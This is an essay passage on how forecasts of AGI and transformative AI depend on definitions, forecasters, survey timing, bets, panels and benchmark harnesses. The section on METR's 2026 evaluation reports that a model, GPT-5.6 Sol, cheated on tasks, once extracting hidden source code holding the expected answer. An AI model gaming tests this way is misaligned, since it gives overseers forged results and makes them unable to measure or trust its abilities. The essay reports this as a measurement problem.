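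This reconciliation requires a 37.5% chance that AGI arrives and never produces such growth. Many economists would find that modest, given the bottlenecks they expect. But a forecaster who believes that AGI almost guarantees explosive growth can't reconcile the dates this way. With q at 95%, the chance of AGI has to reach only about 53%. On a straight line between the two points above, that happens in 2033, which puts the median for growth around 2037. A gap of twenty years is therefore incoherent for this forecaster.

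Two other explanations don't require any forecaster to hold odd beliefs. The questions may attract different people, and those who choose to forecast the delay after AGI may be the ones who take explosive growth seriously. "AGI" may also mean different things in different questions. A system that passes four tests could exist many years before one that can do physical work cheaply, and a four-year delay makes much more sense after the second. If a forecaster expected the first system in 2032 and the second in 2048, explosive growth four years after the second would again come in 2052.

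Nobody can tell from the medians alone which explanation is right. To find out, the same people would have to answer three questions: when AGI of a stated kind will arrive, whether it will ever produce 25% growth, and how long that will take if it does.

### Below 1% by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave one of the lowest published estimates in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay competition. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable human tasks at human cost or less. This definition concerns the price and range of the work, rather than a comparison with the Industrial Revolution like Karnofsky's. They divided the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimated the probability of each by 2043, given that the earlier ones succeed.

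| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| The cost of running AI falls below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity increases massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the process | 70% |
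| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives a 0.4% chance of success. No single step is close to impossible, and seven of the ten are more likely than not. The result is low because all ten steps must succeed, and their average probability (the geometric mean) is 58%.

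Much of this is due to the definition. A forecaster who only wants to know whether anyone will have built AI with the necessary abilities, at any cost and without a body, could leave out the steps on price, robots and mass production of chips. Dividing out these three steps raises the result more than twentyfold, from 0.4% to about 9%. This is approximate, because the remaining probabilities might change without those steps.

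A long chain can also produce a small number by accident. If each of the ten probabilities were 80%, the product would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%, so moderate pessimism at every step compounds into extreme pessimism overall. Each estimate also has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, which is hard to do honestly. If researchers had already invented algorithms for AGI and taught it to learn faster than people, an enormous amount of money would go into making it cheap, and someone who vividly imagined that world might give that step far more than 16%. The method is still useful because a reader who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong.

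Comparing Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate with forecasts of HLMI shows how much of their pessimism comes from the definition. HLMI is a similar milestone, but it doesn't require mass production of chips, and the researchers who forecast it could ignore wars, pandemics and other severe disruptions. Keeping only the first four steps of the estimate gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6, or 2.3%, which is about six times the full estimate. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave about 50% by 2042, which is still more than twenty times higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly disagreed with the researchers about AI, and would have been far more sceptical under almost any definition.

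### Different forecasters

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later posting of their survey, gives the median year for a 50% chance as 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 2048 among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI researchers. It is surprising that the medians differed by only ten years, since people who attend a conference on AGI presumably tend to think it is coming and would be expected to give an earlier date.

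The choice between mean and median made a larger difference than the choice of group. At the philosophy conference the median answer was 2048, but the mean was 2092. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past, so a few very late answers raised the mean without equally early answers to balance them. Comparing one group's mean with another group's median could therefore suggest a disagreement of about half a century that doesn't exist.

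More recent surveys show larger differences between groups. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and a sample of American adults about the same milestones. By 2030, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. The staff may be better informed, since they use the newest models every day. They may also have joined the company because they already expected rapid progress, and many will become richer if they are right. The survey can't separate these explanations.

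Another of its questions asks people about their own current work, so its meaning depends on who is answering. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of that work by 2030. A programmer and a nurse could hold the same beliefs about AI and answer differently because their jobs differ. The answers about Nobel-level discoveries measure disagreement about AI itself much better. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work anticipated higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. The staff and the public seem to disagree more about how fast AI will improve than about what it would then do to jobs.

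Sometimes the choice of forecasters matters more than the definition. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AGI, which it defined to exclude physical work and allow for costs higher than a person's. AGI in this sense is a far easier milestone than HLMI and should come first, perhaps by many years. But the panel's median expert gave 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, while the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for HLMI. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, which makes the gap wider still.

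The timing of the surveys doesn't explain this either, because AI Impacts asked more than a year before the institute did, and forecasts had mostly been getting earlier. A small part of the difference may come from the time the panel would take to agree that AGI exists. The rest most likely comes from who answered and how they were asked. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at AI conferences, and only about a tenth of them replied in the latest edition. Portfolio adds that this edition probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

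Track records don't help much in adjusting for differences between forecasters. Nobody has a record on questions about events decades away, and a good record on questions that resolve within a year is weak evidence of skill at predicting when such events will happen.

### Different dates of asking

A forecast for a fixed definition also changes over time. The researchers' median forecast for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other nineteen are due to a change in the forecast date. The median date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT became popular, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

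Individual forecasters can change their minds faster than that, and in both directions. Lifland's median for AGI was 2033 in July 2025, moved later, to 2035, that November, and was still at the beginning of 2035 in January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. One reason was that he had seen what Claude Opus 4.6 could do and lowered his requirement for an automated coder from completing tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, to completing tasks that take one year. He kept the same definition of an automated coder but changed his mind about which measurement corresponded to it.

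By August his median date for full automation of coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. The medians don't show how unsure Halstead and Lifland were. Halstead still gave a 10% chance that it would take until 2050 or later, and Lifland gave the same chance to October 2070 or later. All three gave a 10% chance of full automation by a date between January and June 2027, but their dates for a 90% chance spanned forty years.

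In November all of them moved again, mostly because of one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that roughly 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The definition hadn't changed, but the median moved three years in three months, which is close to the gap between the two Metaculus lists.

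Forecasts of the same milestone, made by the same forecasters in the same month, still vary somewhat with the method. Extrapolating from what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. A simple extrapolation of the AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and the project's full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

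Other people read the same report and changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also thinks many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their work was going. If he is right, the sudden shift in November reflects when forecasters paid attention as much as when the evidence appeared.

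Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's well-known chart give dates that are much too early. The chart measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete on a benchmark, where a computer can mark the result as right or wrong. Naam compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the tasks AI can handle in that work are much shorter. At 80% reliability, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

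This is again partly a dispute about definitions. The length of task that AI can do is different for tidy problems than for the untidy work of a real company, so a forecaster who uses the trend on tidy problems to predict when AI will handle company work will get the date wrong even if the trend continues. But Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's report, which concerns the speed of research at Anthropic. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released any in the same detail. AI might be speeding up one company's research a good deal while still failing at most long tasks in other companies. The forecast date would then depend on whether the milestone is defined by research or by other work.

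## Writing questions that can be settled

It is hard to write a forecasting question about transformative AI that is both rigorous and relevant. A table of statistics can settle "Will world output rise by 30% in a year?", but the answer could be no even if AI had completely remade the world. "Will AI transform civilisation?" covers every case that matters, but people might still be arguing about the answer a generation later. Tetlock described this trade-off for ordinary policy questions. It is worse for transformative AI because the event is so large and may be spread over decades.

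### Hikers entering a cloud

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasters can accept vague thresholds. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, he compares forecasters to hikers climbing a mountain that rises through a layer of cloud. The haze thickens and thins gradually, so no single step takes them into the cloud, yet at some point they are plainly inside it and later plainly above it. The idea of the cloud still helped them plan, because they knew to bring ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view.

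In the comparison, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Ord concedes that such concepts are much less useful near the boundary, and he thinks the concept of AGI is already becoming unclear. An article in *Nature* had argued in February that existing AI qualified as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher, but he agrees that this is debatable.

His own threshold is the point at which AI dramatically changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its aims weren't those people intended), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picked this point because it matters most for planning, since people would usually want their plans to produce results before then.

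One reader objected that these examples are as vague as the term they are meant to explain. People might disagree for years about whether AI could take over, and it is unclear how "permanently unemployable" differs from "unemployed". Another reader thought the three events might happen years apart. A third asked which half of people Ord meant, since about a quarter of the world's workers were in farming in 2019, and AI might affect most of them only indirectly.

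Ord's essay is also ambiguous about whether transformative AI must meet one condition or both. He joins his examples with "or", but when he gives his median date, 2038, he defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned *and* is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A milestone that requires both conditions can't arrive before one that requires only one, and if research speeds up several years before AI could take over, it could arrive several years later.

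Ord replied to the first objection that no crisp definition he knew of would serve his purpose. He wants to know the deadline for work on AI risk, such as the date by which researchers must have solved alignment. If he forecast when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would also need to forecast how that date relates to the deadline and work out how hard the last 1% of those jobs are. People might keep some of those jobs because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have no bearing on the deadline. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports the same 2038 median five months later, and by then the definition explicitly included "the deadline for alignment".

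This is a good defence for somebody planning a career. Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, so a five-year dispute about when transformative AI begins would hardly affect his plans. The defence is weaker for anyone who wants to compare or score forecasts. When the question is vague, each forecaster still has to predict privately which abilities would lead to which changes, and two people may both say 2038 after making very different predictions. Ord lists using the same words to forecast different things among the common mistakes about timelines.

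### A bet on five pictures

The simplest way to write a question that can be settled is to name a fixed test. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years AI would master "image compositionality", the ability to combine the right things in the right way. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the image generators of the time tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

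The test was five such prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular." If the two disagreed, a writer known as Gwern would judge. The terms were unusually careful for a $100 bet, but they still led to a long dispute.

After three months, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, citing pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, so Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had his staff check the images. They accepted one of the five. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

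Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and forecasters put the chance at 90%. Chen accepted the images for two of the five prompts, but a win required three, so the question resolved as no. The forecasters may have been right about how fast image models would improve but wrong about how strict Chen would be. Naming a judge makes a question resolvable, but forecasters then also have to predict how the judge will decide.

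A judge may also become unavailable. When a new version of Imagen seemed to pass in late 2024, Alexander tried to contact Chen but got no answer. One tester counted four successes, while Alexander counted three. He let the bet run until June 2025, when a model from OpenAI got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

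Vitor also conceded, but complained about how Alexander had behaved. Alexander (2025) wrote in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the two had agreed to let robots stand in for people, because some early models refused to draw humans. In *Open Thread 390*, however, he admitted that he had slightly changed the terms to deal with the models' limitations, and had claimed victory twice, without consulting Vitor, and he apologised. The change Vitor had in mind was presumably the rule about robots.

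The bet's five prompts were easy to check, but even an undisputed result couldn't have settled Vitor's original doubt about whether the models understood how the parts of a scene fit together. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that Alexander had strong grounds to claim the specific bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander himself found that the winning model still failed on a longer prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, which he attributed to something like limited working memory.

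A larger stake gives the parties more reason to argue about the definition. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a definition of AGI and a process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the wording, quotes a February 2026 joint statement in which the companies said both were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. The companies may have had other reasons for the change, but one result is that no judge has to rule on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to determine what the companies owe each other.

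### Panels and councils

A panel depends less on one person's taste or availability, but forecasters have to predict what its members will believe, as they do for the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using such predictions when no objective answer will come for decades, by scoring people partly on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. These scores are available immediately, and a person who understands why others disagree probably understands the subject better. But someone who thinks the others are all wrong still scores best by predicting their mistaken judgments, so the score can't show whether the group is right.

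A resolution council is a standing panel that gives verdicts on many questions. *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Terraform and Goldhaber, introduced a council of researchers with technical expertise in AI, a dictionary of standard terms, and a database of 76 questions. Question writers can ask the council in advance for a verdict at a future date, and its organisers may choose the voting members at random. A public record of past verdicts helps forecasters see how members interpret a term.

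A council works best when the facts exist and it only has to interpret them. It could look at a patent and decide whether AI did most of the design, but it would have much more trouble judging how much risk of human extinction came from training a particular model. The people who proposed the extinction question, in a later list for Open Philanthropy, noted that a council wouldn't necessarily have more information than the forecasters did, which would largely defeat the purpose of asking it. For a question about 2060, the council must also still have members in that year.

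Question writers have been unable to define some concepts satisfactorily, even with expert advice. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century. Its researchers first wanted to define existential catastrophe much as Ord does, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent dystopia. After several interviews they still had no satisfactory rule for identifying either lost potential or dystopia, so they settled for extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Advisers who were worried about AI thought this would cover enough of the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a similar choice in other work by the institute, which asked separately about extinction and about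 catastrophes.

A critic suggested bringing AI takeover back in by asking whether the AIs in control would find it easy to kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The question would have to exclude AIs that people had deliberately chosen as their successors and would still approve of on reflection. The critic regretted that the wording had to be so complex. Even a complete record of the future might not settle the question, because the answer depends on what AIs *could* do and on what people would think under other circumstances.

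### Several indicators, or a chain of questions

A question writer can add a second measure if the first misses some of the cases that matter. *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of two bets made by Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously. One is with Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the estimate that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. Barnett wins that bet if either world output or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by the start of 2043. In the other bet, with Bryan Caplan, only output counts. If AI built a vast industry that sold nothing to humans, Barnett could beat Sanders and lose to Caplan.

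More indicators catch more real transformations but also raise more false alarms. Suppose two indicators each miss a real transformation 40% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Misses a real transformation | Gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40% | 5% |
| Either of two | 16% | about 10% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% |

In practice the indicators won't be independent. Output and energy use would both miss a permanent dictatorship with ordinary growth, so adding energy use doesn't help with that case.

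Even the parties to a precise bet can lose track of its threshold. In the post announcing his bet, Caplan asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade, though he loses if output rises by 30%.

His bet also lapses if either man dies before it resolves. This makes it a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe because, as Gil puts it, "dead people can't get paid". A bettor might give a 30% chance to explosive growth, 10% to a disaster that kills everyone first, and 60% to neither. He only cares about the futures in which somebody pays, so he bets as if the chance of growth were 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 33%. The odds he accepts don't show that he gives disaster a 10% chance.

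A chain of conditional questions deals directly with Ord's second forecast. The forecaster predicts an early event that will resolve cleanly, and then says how likely the large event is if the early one happens and if it doesn't:

P(large event) = P(early event) × P(large event, given the early one) + P(no early event) × P(large event, given no early one)

Suppose the early event is that by 2030 an AI has run a profitable company for a year with no human decisions. A forecaster gives it a 30% chance, and puts transformative AI by 2040 at 80% if it happens and 30% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 45%. In 2030 her forecast will move to 80% or 30%, so the early question is very informative for her. A question that would move it only from 45% to 46% isn't worth writing.

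In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a systematic version of this method. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of AI risk, turned the answers into 75 questions, and estimated how much the answer to each would inform a forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The method is good at finding out what people really disagree about. Its weakness is that the forecaster's 80% for the link between an early event and transformative AI can't be scored until somebody settles whether transformative AI arrived by 2040, which was the hard question to begin with. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since ten early events that may or may not happen give 1,024.

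### One model, several measurements

The answer to a question with a clear threshold and a named source can still be in doubt if the source publishes more than one number. This happened twice in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. An AI model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each new screen and determines what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness understated the ability of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official table had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations.

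When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. A question asking whether any model would reach 90% by the end of that month would have resolved differently depending on the harness, and someone writing it in the spring could easily have failed to specify one.

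OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra and said the model had saturated the benchmark. Many reports then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. TNW admitted making the same mistake in its own coverage.

Both scores are legitimate. The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. The score with memory features switched on is better evidence of what the system can do for a customer, who will normally have them on. The higher score seems more relevant to a question about when AI gains an ability, but the question has to specify in advance which score counts.

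Neither score settled whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By its count, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, yet the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't be proof, and it noted that these games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. This position is consistent with its definition, since one family of games can't establish that a system could acquire *any* skill. A forecaster who used the benchmark as a stand-in for AGI would therefore have counted Astra as AGI, even though ARC Prize did not make that claim.

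In the other case the measurements differed by far more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

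| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. The tests were already near their limit, since only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The choice of rule also changes the ranking. At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

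The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the way cheating is scored moves the date at which a model passes a given threshold by about a year and a half. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, because an employer wants the work done, not a forged result. But this default may understate what the model could do if it tried the task honestly, and METR says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

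METR finally relied on judgment. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, and that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. A question writer who names METR as the source should still allow for the possibility that a company delays or withholds a result.

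### Rewriting "When will transformative AI arrive?"

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet made in August 2026 that is a useful model for rewriting the question. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The odds imply a 20% chance that MacAskill's side wins.

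The two sides added several clauses within about a day of Moll's first proposal. One requires measuring growth from the peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Another limits the population to humans, because GDP per head would plunge if statisticians counted AI systems as people. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides will use the official third estimate and ignore later revisions. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute, but the two sides haven't chosen one.

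The same care can turn the vague question into one that resolves, though each change costs something.

1. **"When will transformative AI arrive?"** This has no threshold, and the date could be that of an invention or of its effects.
2. **"In what year will AI first have changed the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did?"** This asks about an effect, so a system locked in a laboratory no longer counts. But "as much as" could refer to living standards or growth rates.
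3. **"In what year will world output first be at least 15% higher than in any earlier year?"** Now there is a number, but the question no longer mentions AI, and a dispute about the figures could still change the answer.
4. **"In what year, up to 2100, will the International Monetary Fund's first full-year estimate put world output at least 15% above any earlier year? If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the next year's estimate decides. Later revisions don't count."** A clerk could settle this, provided the question also names a replacement source.
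5. **The same, with the addition: "and at least five of nine named economists agree within a year that growth would have been less than half as high without AI."** This restores the cause. It also brings back judges, who have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the question needs a way to replace those who die or resign.

The fifth version is a good question about economic growth, but it would resolve as "not by 2100" even if AI put every government under the control of a small group while output grew at 3%. Adding "or if the panel agrees that AI has changed civilisation just as much in some other way" would bring back the original question, and forecasters would spend most of their effort guessing how the panel would read that clause.

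It seems better to ask about power separately. A second panel could vote each January on whether AI systems, or the people who control them, hold power over most of humanity that nobody could realistically take back. The forecaster then gives a date for each question and, as Ord's reply requires, the probability that either event would amount to a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody may ever be able to score that probability, but writing it down lets readers see whether two forecasters disagree about growth or about what growth would mean.

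### Five definitions and six scenarios

Applying definitions to invented futures before anyone forecasts with them can reveal which cases they miss. The six scenarios below assume the following:

- **Legal ban:** AI could do every job more cheaply than people, but all large governments forbid any use beyond testing.
- **Takeover:** AI seizes control from humanity, and world output halves.
- **8% growth:** AI, used wherever it pays, keeps the world economy growing at 8% a year for twenty years.
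- **Rebound:** Without any help from AI, world output falls by a quarter in a depression and regains its old level within a year.
- **Surveillance:** Governments across most of the world use AI to make their rule permanent. The AI is good at little else, and growth stays at 3%.
- **Slow automation:** AI takes a century to master every job, and growth never exceeds 4%.

"Explosive growth" in the table uses Open Philanthropy's threshold of 30% a year. Ord's column uses the definition that goes with his median, which requires both the ability to take over and a doubled rate of progress.

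| Scenario | Karnofsky, rough definition | Cotra, tenfold growth if widely used | Explosive growth | HLMI | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ban | No | Depends on whether a ban makes use unprofitable | No | Yes | No, research is no faster |
| Takeover | Yes | Probably | No | Not necessarily | Only if progress has also doubled |
| 8% growth | Disputed | No | No | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Rebound | No | No | Yes, read literally | No | No |
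| Surveillance | Probably | No | No | No | No |
| Slow automation | Yes, but in no clear year | No | No | Yes, at the end | Perhaps, near the end |

Only the scenario without AI counts as explosive growth, because regaining the old level takes growth of 33%. The definition would exclude all six scenarios if it measured growth from the previous peak, as Barnett's and MacAskill's bets do. However, the report that uses the term is about growth itself and does not propose explosive growth as a test for every kind of transformation.

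Growth of 8% for twenty years is the hardest case for Karnofsky's definition, because a panel could reasonably vote either way. World output would more than quadruple, a larger rise than Britain's between 1760 and 1840. But the growth rate would be less than three times its recent level, a smaller multiple than Broadberry's figures give for Britain's growth after 1700 compared with before. Growth of 8% would also fall short of the 10% that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called the real benchmark for AI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

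Karnofsky's definition is the only one that probably includes permanent rule through surveillance. He listed surveillance among the technologies that might drive a transition, and most people would consider the worldwide end of political freedom comparable to the Industrial Revolution, even if incomes kept rising at the usual rate. A judge would still have to establish that the rule was permanent, and a regime that looked unbreakable after ten years might still collapse, as several dictatorships have.

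Slow automation would satisfy Karnofsky's definition without giving a date when it was met. Machines could be doing all the work by the end of the century, and nobody would doubt that civilisation had changed, but a panel that met every January to judge the question would probably have found each year much like the one before. HLMI does give a date, the year in which AI masters the last task, but most of the transition would already have happened by then.
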